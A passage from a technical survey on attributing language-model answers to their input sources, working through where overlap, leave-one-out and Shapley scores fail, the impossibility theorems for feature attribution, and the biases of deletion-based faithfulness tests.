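| Sketching | Slopes and higher derivatives | Set by the target error, not by $n$ | Partly, deletes a few sources and estimates the rest |
| Average attention | Attention weights | Almost nothing if stored | No |
| AT2 | Attention weights of each head | Less than one pass, after about 64,000 for training | Only during training |

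## Arguments from simple cases: where each score must go wrong

Some failures of these scores follow from their definitions. The Dana example, in which a note about shellfish led a model to recommend Casa Verde over Ocean Grill, shows most of them.

### Four cases against overlap

An overlap score depends only on the text of the source and the answer. Two models might both write "Book Casa Verde for Dana on Friday", one because it used the shellfish note and the other because it always picks the last restaurant in the question. Each source gets the same overlap score for both models, so the scores can't be faithful to both.

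The table lists five notes that might be in the input. Recall is unigram recall, excluding stop words. The last column assumes a model that understands the notes and acts on them.

| Note | Words shared with the answer | Recall | Effect of deleting the note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She is allergic to prawns and crab | None | 0 | Casa Verde becomes less likely |
| Dana wanted to book dinner for Friday | dana, book, friday | 0.60 | Almost none |
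| Ocean Grill is closed for repairs | None | 0 | Casa Verde becomes less likely |
| Dana prefers Casa Verde to Ocean Grill | dana, casa, verde | 0.50 | Casa Verde becomes less likely |
| Dana prefers Ocean Grill to Casa Verde | dana, casa, verde | 0.50 | Casa Verde becomes more likely |

The allergy note paraphrases session A, which had a recall of 0.25 only because it contained Dana's name. Stemming or a list of synonyms wouldn't help, because the answer doesn't mention food.

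The booking note scores highest because it repeats the question's words. Ignoring every word that appears in the question doesn't fix this, because the question names both restaurants. No word of the answer is left to match, so all the notes score zero. The same thing happens whenever a question lists the possible answers.

Sources can also share vocabulary with each other, which inflates all their scores. *Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting from each source what it has in common with another. Doing this with the words of the original sessions A and B removes "dana" from both. That leaves A with no matches and B with "book" and "friday", so B, the wrong source, still scores higher.

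The closure note names the restaurant that the model should avoid, so an answer that follows the note won't contain its words. If the model ignored the note and answered "Book Ocean Grill for Dana on Friday", the note's recall would be 0.50. The note therefore gets a positive overlap score only when the model doesn't follow it.

The two preference notes contain the same words in a different order, so Jaccard overlap, unigram recall and BM25 give both the same score, even though one argues for the answer and the other against it.

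### When overlap is right

There is a kind of case where overlap works very well. Suppose one note gives Dana's confirmation code as QV7418, the user asks for the code, and the model answers "QV7418". A match on that string identifies the right source under three conditions:

1. Only one source contains the string, and no other source gives the same information in another form.
2. The string doesn't appear elsewhere in the input, including the question, and the model can't work it out from what does.
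3. If we deleted the source, the model would produce the string with negligible probability, whether from training or by guessing.

The third condition does most of the logical work. Let $p$ be the probability of the answer with the source present, and $\varepsilon$ the probability that the model would write the string without it. The answer contains the string, so its own probability without the source is at most $\varepsilon$, and

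$$\text{likelihood drop} \;\geq\; \ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon}$$

With $p = 0.90$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the drop is at least 13.7. The other two conditions ensure that the match points to a single source and rule out common ways for the third condition to fail.

A text search can partly check the first two conditions but not the third, which is about what the model would do without the source. To check that, someone has to run the model without the source or know that the string is new, for example because they generated it at random.

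Short strings often fail the first condition. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) searched long documents for a fact's key strings to find where the fact was repeated. The search found 88% of the pages that repeated a fact, but only a quarter of the pages it flagged did so, because figures such as "41%" recur with unrelated meanings.

Even when all three conditions hold, the match doesn't rule out that other sources influenced the answer. If the input contains two codes and another note says to use the one from the newer booking, that note also determined the answer, even though it shares no words with the answer.

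### Redundant sources and jointly needed sources

Leave-one-out handles all five notes in the table correctly if each is the only note on its subject. Its trouble starts when sources interact. Replace the parking note from earlier with a new session C, and keep session B in the input throughout. Consider two versions of the story:

- **Redundancy.** Sessions A and C both say that Dana cannot eat shellfish, so either one is enough.
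- **Joint need.** Session A says that Dana has the same allergy as her brother, and session C says that her brother is allergic to shellfish. Neither helps without the other.

The probability of "Book Casa Verde for Dana on Friday" might then be:

| Sessions present | Redundancy | Joint need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and C | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Only A | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Only C | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.30 |

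These probabilities give the following scores, as changes in log-probability:

| Score | Redundancy | Joint need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out, for A and C each | 0 | 1.10 |
| Sum of the two leave-one-out scores | 0 | 2.20 |
| Drop when both A and C are missing | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Shapley value, for A and C each | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Under redundancy, leave-one-out gives each duplicate note a score of zero, which is a familiar result. Under joint need, it gives each note the whole effect, so the scores add up to twice the total. Each score still correctly measures what happens if exactly one session is removed. It is a mistake, however, to read a zero as "the answer doesn't depend on this information", or to add the scores together.

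Shapley values always add up to the total effect, but here they are the same in both stories. The first note added gets the whole effect under redundancy and the second gets it under joint need, so each note averages 0.55 either way. A linear fit to the log-odds, as in ContextCite but without the LASSO penalty, also gives each note the same weight in both stories (1.52). Someone can safely delete session C to save space under redundancy but not under joint need, and they can't tell from either set of scores which situation they are in.

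The missing information is the interaction between the notes. Write $v$ for the log-probability of the answer given a set of sessions. The quantity

$$v(A, C) - v(A) - v(C) + v(\varnothing)$$

is −1.10 under redundancy and +1.10 under joint need. No assignment of one number per source can represent this. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, measure the problem by adding sets of features to an empty input and comparing the true change in output with the sum of the features' scores. In either of our stories, the errors over all the subsets total at least 1.10, whatever scores we choose for A and C.

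You et al. study models that add up one term per feature. They prove a lower bound on these models' error for functions in which features multiply each other, and the bounds they computed grew exponentially with the number of features. The error can fall to zero if groups of features can have their own scores. In the joint-need case, one score of 1.10 for the pair is enough. The redundancy case requires 1.10 for each note and −1.10 for the pair. Finding the right groups is difficult, since twenty sources already form 190 pairs.

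More copies make the problem worse. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three AI agents that give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points whether one, two or all three contribute. Leave-one-out gives each agent zero, and the Shapley value gives each 14/3, or about 4.67. Four copies of the shellfish note would likewise have Shapley values of about 0.27 each, and could all rank below a single note with an effect of 0.30. Knowledge the model learned in training acts like another copy, but deleting text from the input doesn't remove it.

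*MaxShapley* (2025) defines value so that copies compete for credit. It splits an answer into key points, has a language model rate how well each source supports each point, and, for each point, counts only the highest-rated source in a set. This makes exact Shapley values easy to compute. But the ratings measure support rather than reliance, and counting only the best source misses cases where two notes support a point only in combination.

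Philosophers call the redundancy case overdetermination. It defeats the "but-for" test, which counts an event as a cause if the outcome wouldn't have happened without it. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) describes a common fix, which counts an event as a cause if the outcome depends on it in some scenario, where other things may differ from how they actually were. Session A then counts as a cause, because it makes a difference when session C is missing. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which holds other things at their actual values. Under this definition, the two sessions together count as a cause, but neither does alone.

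A related case is preemption, in which either of two causes could produce the outcome but only one does. For example, the model may have taken the allergy from session A and would have used session C only if A were missing. Deleting A, C or both gives the same results as it would if the model had used both sessions. Yuan and colleagues therefore separate three questions, of which deletion can answer only the first two: whether the answer needs a particular passage, whether it depends on the fact in that passage, and which copy of the fact the model used.

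Real documents often state the same fact more than once. Yuan and colleagues found that, for 19.5% of the questions in one set about long PDFs, a required fact also appeared outside the marked evidence. The same was true of 14 of 26 questions about financial reports, which repeat their figures in several statements. An AI model did the annotation, and a human review of a sample suggests that it missed some copies, so the true rate may be higher.

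They then took questions that models had answered correctly and covered the marked evidence but left a copy visible elsewhere. Across four models, 76% to 94% of the answers stayed correct. When they also covered every known copy, only 20% to 53% stayed correct. The samples were small (25 to 32 answers per model), but for roughly half of these answers, a test that covers only one passage would wrongly suggest that the fact didn't matter.

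ContextCite's scores fit the arithmetic. For facts with copies, the marked passage scored about a third as much as it did for facts without copies, and its average rank was 13.0 instead of 2.7. All the copies together scored about as much as a single passage without copies. Cohen-Wang and colleagues anticipated that a linear model might fail when many sources repeat the same information. They suggest setting aside a few random deletions to check whether the fitted weights predict their effects. That check would detect an interaction, but it wouldn't identify the sources involved.

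Yuan and colleagues also tried to find the copies automatically and cover them together. This closed 78% of the gap between covering one passage and covering all the annotated ones, so the practical problem is partly solvable.

### What a likelihood drop leaves out

A drop in probability doesn't have to change the answer. Suppose the model chooses between the two restaurants and always writes the more probable one. If deleting a note lowers Casa Verde's probability from 0.90 to 0.60, the likelihood drop is 0.41, but the model still recommends Casa Verde. If deleting a note lowers it from 0.52 to 0.48, the drop is 0.08, but the recommendation changes. The drop needed to change the answer is 0.59 when Casa Verde starts at 0.90 and 0.04 when it starts at 0.52, so no fixed threshold works for both.

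If the software samples its answers from the probabilities, the fall from 0.90 to 0.60 matters more, because it makes Casa Verde 30 percentage points less frequent. How much the drop changes the behaviour therefore depends on how the software picks tokens.

Log-probability scores can also mislead when answers are long. The chain rule in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* implies that the drop for a whole answer is the sum of the drops for its tokens. Suppose the model writes a friendly 50-token reply in which only one token, the start of "Casa", depends on session A. If deleting A lowers that token's log-probability by 1.10, the average drop per token is 0.022, which is easy to mistake for noise. Deleting the note "keep replies friendly" might lower every token's log-probability by 0.03, for a total of 1.50. The note would then score higher than session A on both the sum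 and the average, even though it had no effect on the choice of restaurant.

Scoring only the words "Casa Verde" fixes this, but it can miss a source for a different reason. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age follows from the first sentence, so removing the source of the birth year may have little effect on the age's probability. If our model writes "Dana can't eat shellfish, so book Casa Verde", teacher forcing keeps the first half of the answer when session A is removed. The model can still read about the allergy there, so the drop for "Casa Verde" may be close to zero. The same problem can arise in any answer that states its reasons before its conclusion.

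Deleting text can also change the meaning of what remains. In another of their examples, one sentence says where John lives, the next says where Charlie lives, and a third begins with "He". Without Charlie's sentence, "He" refers to John. A booking note that happens to supply the name for "She is allergic to prawns and crab" could get a large score for the same reason.

### Why confidence cannot identify a source

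A confidence score is one number for the whole answer, so it could be the same whether a model needed session A, session B or neither.

Combining confidence with overlap doesn't solve this problem. The confidence threshold in Anand and colleagues' memory system either keeps or discards all the overlap scores, so it can't change their order.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that two of the axioms satisfied by Shapley values and integrated gradients can make these scores useless for predicting how a model responds to changes. The scores have a reputation for being more principled than others because they satisfy such axioms.

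The first axiom is completeness. The scores must add up to the difference between the model's output on the real input and its average output on a baseline:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the input, $\Phi_j$ the score of feature $j$ and $\mu$ the baseline, which can be one reference input or a whole dataset. The second axiom, linearity, applies when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. It requires each feature's score to equal the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients satisfy both axioms, as does SHAP, a popular method that computes Shapley values for a model's features.

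Bilodeau and colleagues imagine a user who wants to know how the output changes when feature $j$ moves a short distance from its current value. The user has two hypotheses, such as "the output stays flat" and "the output rises", and must choose between them using only the scores. The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the short distance that the user is asking about.
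- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, every test based on the scores satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where each term is the test's worst success rate over all the models that fit one of the hypotheses. A coin flip achieves equality, so the scores give no guarantee better than guessing.

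The idea behind the proof can be shown with a single feature whose current value is 0 and whose baseline is 1. Completeness requires the score to equal $f(0) - f(1)$. A model that is flat near 0 but falls by 5 on the way to 1 therefore gets a score of 5, while a model that rises steeply near 0 but returns to its starting level at 1 gets a score of 0. We can give a model any score, whatever its behaviour near 0, by changing it only near the baseline.

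This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, and SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data. They also prove that the gradient always gives the correct answer for small enough changes, but this guarantee doesn't cover larger ones.

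The theorem applies less directly to sources that we either keep or delete. Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, but these sources have only two. The theorem does cover integrated gradients over a model's embeddings, as long as the question is about a small change to the embeddings.

However, the two-session example gives a similar result for Shapley values with deletable sources. Session A's Shapley value is

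$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(A) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(A, C) - v(C)\big]$$

The second bracket is the effect of deleting A from the real input. The first bracket is computed from inputs without C and can have any value, so a Shapley value of 0.55 is compatible with a deletion effect of 0, 1.10 or a negative number.

Other counterexamples exist for discrete inputs. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that, for some classifiers, Shapley values rank features provably irrelevant to a prediction above relevant ones. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) gives a small example in which the feature that influences the prediction gets a score of zero.

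Bilodeau and colleagues propose getting around the theorem by deciding exactly what you want to know and querying the model to test it. If the output can't change faster than a known rate, random queries near the input will find any large enough effect with a probability that approaches 1. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 queries detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For sources, the equivalent is to delete the source or group you care about and see how the output changes, which takes little compute for one group but is impossible to do for all of them.

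Later work looks for assumptions under which explanations become useful. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if the models consistent with it form a less complex set than the models considered at the start. By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if it could be any decision tree. Gradients become informative if we know that the model's slopes and curvature are small, and SHAP does if we know that the trees are shallow. A developer could also make an explanation informative by guaranteeing that it holds throughout a region around the input. These results are more useful in theory than in practice, because nobody has such guarantees for how a large language model responds to deleted text.

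Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, blame these failures on the axioms imposed on attribution methods. They show that completeness and linearity, together with a rule that a feature with no effect must score zero, force a method to behave like gradient times input on nearly linear models. They instead keep only linearity and build scores from very simple functions. This allows a wider choice of methods but doesn't show that any of them predicts what a model will do.

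In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a separate result about strongly correlated features, which they checked in the proof language Lean. Retraining can produce equally good models that rank two such features in opposite orders, so no fixed ranking can order all the features and also match every model. They propose averaging over many models and reporting a tie. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a deployed language model, which is a single fixed model, but it is also sensible to report a tie for two copies of the same note.

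### Predictions for the experiments

If these arguments describe real models and not just invented restaurants, experiments should show the following:

- Overlap should do well when researchers plant a random code or an invented fact in one document. It should do badly when a misleading document repeats the question's words, and worse still when the deciding source works by exclusion.
- Leave-one-out should miss sources whose content is available from another source or from the model's memory, which is one reason that Abbas and colleagues give for its weak results on edited facts.
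- Confidence should be no help in choosing between sources. If it predicts reliance across different answers, the likely reason is that it correlates with what the model already knew.
- Scores for the deciding words should work better than averages over long answers, except when the answer states the relevant fact earlier on.
- Tests that grade a score by deleting its top-ranked source should favour leave-one-out, because its score for each source is the measured result of that same deletion.

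## Deletion tests of faithfulness, and their bias towards deletion methods

Nobody knows which sources a language model relied on, so researchers usually test attribution scores by deleting text. If a method ranks a source highly and the source did matter, deleting it should make the original answer much less likely. This is a sensible test, but leave-one-out and several of its rivals also compute their scores by deleting text and measuring how much less likely the answer becomes, so the test is biased towards them.

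### How the tests work

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two tests for models that classify text, called comprehensiveness and sufficiency:

$$\text{Comp} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{Suff} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Here $x$ is the input, $r$ is the part that the attribution method ranks highest, and $m(\cdot)_j$ is the probability of the label $j$ that the model originally chose. Comprehensiveness is how much that probability falls when $r$ is removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much it falls when only $r$ remains, so lower is better.

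Both tests also work for a fixed answer. In the Dana example, "Book Casa Verde for Dana on Friday" has probability 0.90 with both notes, 0.88 with only the shellfish note and 0.30 with only the booking note. A method that ranks the shellfish note first gets a comprehensiveness of 0.60 and a sufficiency of 0.02. Unigram recall ranks the booking note first, so it gets a comprehensiveness of 0.02 and a sufficiency of 0.60.

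The result depends on how much text $r$ contains. DeYoung and colleagues therefore repeat the deletion with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results. They also report the score for a random ordering of the tokens.

For generated answers, Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the top-$k$ log-probability drop, which is the likelihood drop after deleting the $k$ sources that a method ranks highest:

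$$\text{Top-}k\text{-drop} = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus \text{top}_k, Q)$$

With $k = 1$, ranking the shellfish note first scores 1.10 and ranking the booking note first scores 0.02.

The top-$k$ drop ignores every source below the cut-off. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Cohen-Wang and colleagues borrowed from research on tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, uses all the scores:

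1. Keep a random subset of the sources and compute the probability of the original answer.
2. Add up the attribution scores of the sources in the subset. This sum is the method's prediction.
3. Repeat for many subsets, then compute the rank correlation between the sums and the probabilities.

Leave-one-out scores the shellfish note 1.10 and the booking note 0.02, which puts all four subsets of the notes in the right order, for an LDS of 1. Unigram recall scores them 0.25 and 0.60, which swaps the two subsets that keep only one note. Its LDS is still 0.8, because any positive scores correctly rank keeping both notes as best and keeping neither as worst. This raises the LDS less when an input has dozens of sources and only a few matter.

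Like leave-one-out, the top-1 drop misses the influence of duplicated sources. If there are two copies of the shellfish note, deleting one leaves the other, so a method would do better on the test by ranking the booking note first. Deleting more sources at a time helps if the method ranks both copies near the top.

Two older tests are ROAR ("remove and retrain") and randomisation checks. ROAR also deletes the top-ranked features from the training data, then trains a new model on what remains and measures its accuracy. The new model has been trained on inputs with deletions, but *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) points out that it is not the model being explained. Randomisation checks, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018, scramble a model's weights and test whether the scores change. Overlap scores for a fixed answer always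 fail this check because they don't use the weights. Passing it shows only that a score depends on the model in some way.

### The circularity objection

LIME did particularly well in the ERASER results. It perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the outputs, much as ContextCite does. On a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.437, compared with 0.180 for gradients, 0.105 for attention and 0.081 for random scores. LIME may be more faithful than the other methods, but it also resembles the deletion test more closely, which may have raised its score.

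Leave-one-out computes the same quantity that the top-1 drop measures, so no method can beat exact leave-one-out on this test. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call it an "oracle" for the test. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) prove that leave-one-out is also unbeatable on two related tests. One checks whether deleting the top word flips a classifier's decision, and the other computes the rank correlation between a method's scores and the effects of single deletions. Leave-one-out scores are those effects, so their correlation is exactly 1, compared with 0.527 for LIME, the next best method in the experiment.

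Zhou and Shah then ask why anyone uses an explanation that doesn't maximise these numbers, if they measure the quality of an explanation. They wrote a search to maximise comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. It builds a ranking one word at a time, keeping the 100 best partial rankings at each step. On a sentiment classifier, the search scored 0.720, against 0.649 for LIME and 0.218 for plain gradients, and it was slightly faster than LIME.

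Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, go further. A deletion test assigns importance to text by deleting it, so it is itself an attribution method, and they argue that it measures only how similar two attribution methods are. To show this, they compared three methods on one sentiment classifier and changed nothing but the edit that the test makes. Leave-one-out deletes a word. Marg averages over likely replacements for it. HEDGE scores a phrase by covering the rest of the sentence with padding. Higher numbers are better:

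| Edit that the test makes | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletes the important words | **0.541** | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replaces them with likely alternatives | 0.378 | **0.391** | 0.324 |
| Pads the unimportant words | 0.935 | 0.928 | **0.978** |

Each method beats the others when the test edits the text the way that method does. Some of the margins are small, but the choice of edit determines which method ranks first.

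The way a test measures the change in the output can introduce its own bias and make an overlap score look faithful. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) had no access to probabilities, so it compared newly generated text with the original sentence. When it used cosine similarity, methods based on matching words got better results, which the paper attributes to surface overlap.

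I think "circular" is too strong for some of these tests. If a user wants to know what the model would have written without a document, deleting it is the right test. A good result then shows that a method that needs few model runs can approximate one that needs many. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry present AT2 this way. They define influence as the effect of removal, and they both train and test on ablations. The LDS also tests prediction, because ContextCite fits its weights to one set of random deletions and has to predict the effects of others, which it could fail to do if the sources interacted strongly.

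A method that measures something other than the effect of deletion will lose on deletion tests even if it is accurate. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* reports that its method beat a simpler version in all 40 comparisons, on two tests that assume deleting high-scoring text should make the output less likely. This is strong evidence about the effects of deleting text, but it is little evidence about the effects of changing a fact in it.

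Some researchers also test their scores with measures the scores weren't fitted to. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) fit their scores to the answer's average log-probability, choosing each new subset of sources based on earlier results. With 40 model runs per answer on HotpotQA, deleting their top-ranked sentence caused a mean drop of 0.521, against 0.475 for SHAP and 0.429 for ContextCite. The three methods ranked in the same order under BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts. On 200 questions, people had marked their top sentence as a supporting fact 78% of the time, compared with 68% for SHAP and 5.5% for random choice. This is reassuring, although people marked the sentences that support the answer, and the model may not have relied on those.

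Zhou and Shah ran a more demanding check. They gave film reviews random labels, inserted words or sentences that revealed the label, and trained models on these reviews. An accurate model has to use the inserted text, and an attribution method can't optimise for the test because it has no access to what was inserted. Their search found every inserted single word. When only positive reviews contained an inserted sentence, 92% of the words it ranked highest were the right ones, compared with 84% for LIME. When positive and negative reviews each had their own kind of sentence, this fell to 67%. Plain gradients reached 70%, although they had done worse on comprehensiveness and sufficiency than every method except random scores. Deleting a positive sentence doesn't turn the review into one with a negative sentence, so the deletions never reproduced the contrast that the model had learned.

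### A test with controlled knowledge

Trinh and colleagues tried to avoid likelihood-based tests by controlling which documents they used to fine-tune the model. Their dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Each comes with six passages, three from the fine-tuning documents and three from held-out documents. GPT-4o chose the most relevant passages and joined them in shuffled order into a single text. The researchers recorded the source of each passage, so they could tell which ones the fine-tuning had covered.

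They used LLaMA3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. The fine-tuning clearly worked on the two smaller models. Accuracy without any passages rose from 42.2% to 76.6% on LLaMA3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% on Qwen3-8B.

Three of the four methods tested, ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, measure how likelihood changes when text is missing. The fourth, TokenShapley, compares the model's hidden states for the answer with those for the passages and divides the credit among the closest matches.

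To grade the methods, Trinh and colleagues replaced likelihood with the accuracy of the model's answers. Write $\text{Acc}$ for accuracy under the stated input:

$$\text{Util} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{top-}k\text{ only}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{all}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{RmI} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{all}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without top-}k}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{all}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}$$

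Util is the share of the passages' benefit that the top $k$ provide on their own, and RmI is the share that is lost when they are removed. The final score, BCS, is $\sqrt{\text{Util} \cdot \text{RmI}}$. Suppose accuracy is 50% with no passages, 90% with all six, 80% with only the top one and 70% with the other five. Util is then 0.75, RmI is 0.50 and BCS is 0.61. BCS was computed on the original models, before fine-tuning.

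These are some of the results for Qwen3-8B. The last column compares each method's ranking of the passages before and after fine-tuning.

| Method | LDS, HotpotQA | Top-1 drop, HotpotQA | BCS for the top passage, WMDP-Cyber++ | Ranking agreement, WMDP-Cyber++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ContextCite | **0.87** | 45.20 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| AttriBoT | 0.85 | **92.24** | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| TracLLM | 0.81 | 88.65 | **0.62** | 0.34 |
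| TokenShapley | 0.12 | 3.47 | 0.30 | **0.42** |

ContextCite had the highest LDS for every model and dataset, and AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out, had the largest top-1 drop on both Qwen models. Both results are expected if the circularity objection is right. On LLaMA3-8B, however, ContextCite had a larger top-1 drop than AttriBoT on the question set TyDi QA (64.23 against 38.94). Exact leave-one-out can't have a smaller top-1 drop than another method on the same sources, so either AttriBoT's approximation was poor there or the set-ups differed.

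A different method, TracLLM, won the accuracy-based test, with the best BCS in seven of nine combinations of model and $k$. Trinh and colleagues conclude that likelihood tests alone are not enough. That seems right, but their evidence is weaker than it looks, because they ran the two kinds of test on different datasets and some of the disagreement may come from the tasks. BCS also still deletes passages, though it doesn't use likelihood. In their implementation, TracLLM takes the larger of a weighted leave-one-out score and the gain in likelihood from a passage on its own. These closely match RmI and Util, so TracLLM has an advantage on this test, much as ContextCite does on the LDS.

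BCS is also noisy. On LLaMA3-8B, deleting TracLLM's top passage removed 75% of the benefit of having passages, but deleting its top two removed only 38%.

The agreement of 0.34 to 0.56 between rankings before and after fine-tuning is a rank-biased overlap, which here puts half its weight on whether the top passage is the same, a quarter on the overlap between the top two, and so on. Two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.32 on average, so some of the rankings agreed hardly better than chance. Fine-tuning may have changed what the model relied on, or the rankings may have been mostly noise from the start, since GPT-4o had picked all six passages for their relevance. Fine-tuning the same models on unrelated documents would help distinguish these explanations.

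Trinh and colleagues converted the scores into guesses about which passages the model had trained on. The share of correct guesses, which they call source separation precision, was close to 0.5 throughout, with a best result of 0.52. This is a reason to be wary of using attribution scores to infer where a fact came from, but it is less clear that the methods failed. The test includes only questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly without any passages, so the model needs neither the familiar passages nor the new ones. A faithful deletion score could therefore be near zero for all six.

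### Should a score change when the model learns the fact?

Trinh and colleagues' overall measure penalises methods whose rankings change after fine-tuning. A defender of ablation would reply that the model's reliance did fall, so the ablation scores should have changed.

Ju and colleagues had already pointed out that slightly rewording an input may change how the model reaches its answer, so a change in attribution scores doesn't show that the method is unreliable, as critics often claim. The argument is stronger here, because fine-tuning changes the weights on purpose. One of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' goals for a context attribution method is that it should not attribute an answer to any part of the context if the answer comes from pre-training. By this standard, the result that needs explaining is that TokenShapley's scores hardly moved after fine-tuning, while those of the three deletion-based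 methods shifted downwards.

However, deletion shows only that the model can do without a passage, and the model may still rely on the passage when it is there. Abbas and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B usually followed a false number in its passages even when it could recall the true one. If Trinh and colleagues' fine-tuned models behave the same way, their reliance fell as measured by deleting passages but not as measured by editing them. One could test this by changing a fact in the passages after fine-tuning and checking whether the answers change to match.

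Either way, a low score is a poor reason to discard a passage. Trinh and colleagues give the same warning about SelfCite, which uses such scores to reward a model for its citations.

### Deletion creates strange inputs

A second objection is that a model may react to the damaged text rather than the missing information. If deletion leaves a sentence such as "Dana eat shellfish", the answer may become less likely just because the model has rarely seen such text. Researchers call inputs that are unlike the training data out-of-distribution.

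Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the usual version of this argument is incomplete. For one trained model, removing the words certainly caused the drop. But the drop doesn't reflect only what the model learned from data, as people expect, because on inputs unlike its training data a model's behaviour also depends on chance factors such as the random initialisation of its weights. Their example is a classifier that learned the sentiment of single words. Replacing an input's only word with a mask token gives an input that never occurred in training, so every explanation compares the real output with an essentially arbitrary one.

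How much this matters for attribution depends on what gets deleted. Retrieval systems often supply varying numbers of passages, so an input with one passage missing is probably ordinary. Deleting half the sentences at random, as ContextCite does, produces a stranger input, and deleting single words produces an even stranger one. Most of the experiments on this problem delete words, so they probably overstate the problem for deleting whole documents.

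Hsia and colleagues improved an existing classifier's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing how it behaves on normal inputs. Text with the important words removed looks different from normal text, so they trained a detector to recognise it and wrapped it around the classifier. When the detector flags an input with the explanation removed, the wrapped model gives the original label a probability of 0, which maximises comprehensiveness. When it flags an input containing only the explanation, the model gives that label a probability of 1, which gives the best possible sufficiency.

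On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89, with no change in the model's accuracy. For explanations that highlighted random words, it rose from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than any of the real methods had scored without the trick. As Hsia and colleagues say, this is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. Such a detector would only be built on purpose, but the result shows that a model's normal behaviour barely constrains its score in a deletion test.

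### Remedies

One remedy is to train the model on inputs with missing words. Hase and colleagues added to each training batch a copy of every example with most of its words removed. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average and made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on inputs with missing words. Unlike ROAR, it allows tests of individual explanations. On one dataset, it also reduced the comprehensiveness of the best explanation found by random search from 55.8 to 31.6 points, so much of the original score seems to have come from the model's unfamiliarity with missing words. For a language model already in use, though, this remedy has the same drawback as retraining in ROAR, because it explains a different model.

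Changing how the test removes words takes less effort. Hase and colleagues compared five methods, removing the same random words with each and measuring the classifiers' accuracy. Accuracy stayed highest when they replaced the words with mask tokens or blocked the model's attention to them. Cutting the words out was up to 4.7 points worse than blocking attention, and setting their embeddings to zero was up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens. Marginalising, which averages the output over likely replacements, should in theory give the most natural inputs, but it was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. This may be because a fluent replacement can add new information. Mask tokens suit the models in this experiment, which were pre-trained with them, but most current language models were not.

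*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* works out marginalising for models that predict text from left to right. The score of the token at position $\mu$ is the log of the answer's probability with the token, divided by its probability with the token unknown. The second of these is

$$p(R \mid P_{-\mu}) = \sum_{t} p(R \mid P_{\mu \to t}) \cdot \frac{p(P_{\mu \to t})}{\sum_{t'} p(P_{\mu \to t'})}$$

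where $P_{-\mu}$ is the prompt with that token unknown and $P_{\mu \to t}$ is the prompt with token $t$ in its place. The fraction is the probability of $t$ given the text on both sides. A left-to-right model doesn't report this directly, so the method uses Bayes' rule to calculate it from the probabilities of whole prompts.

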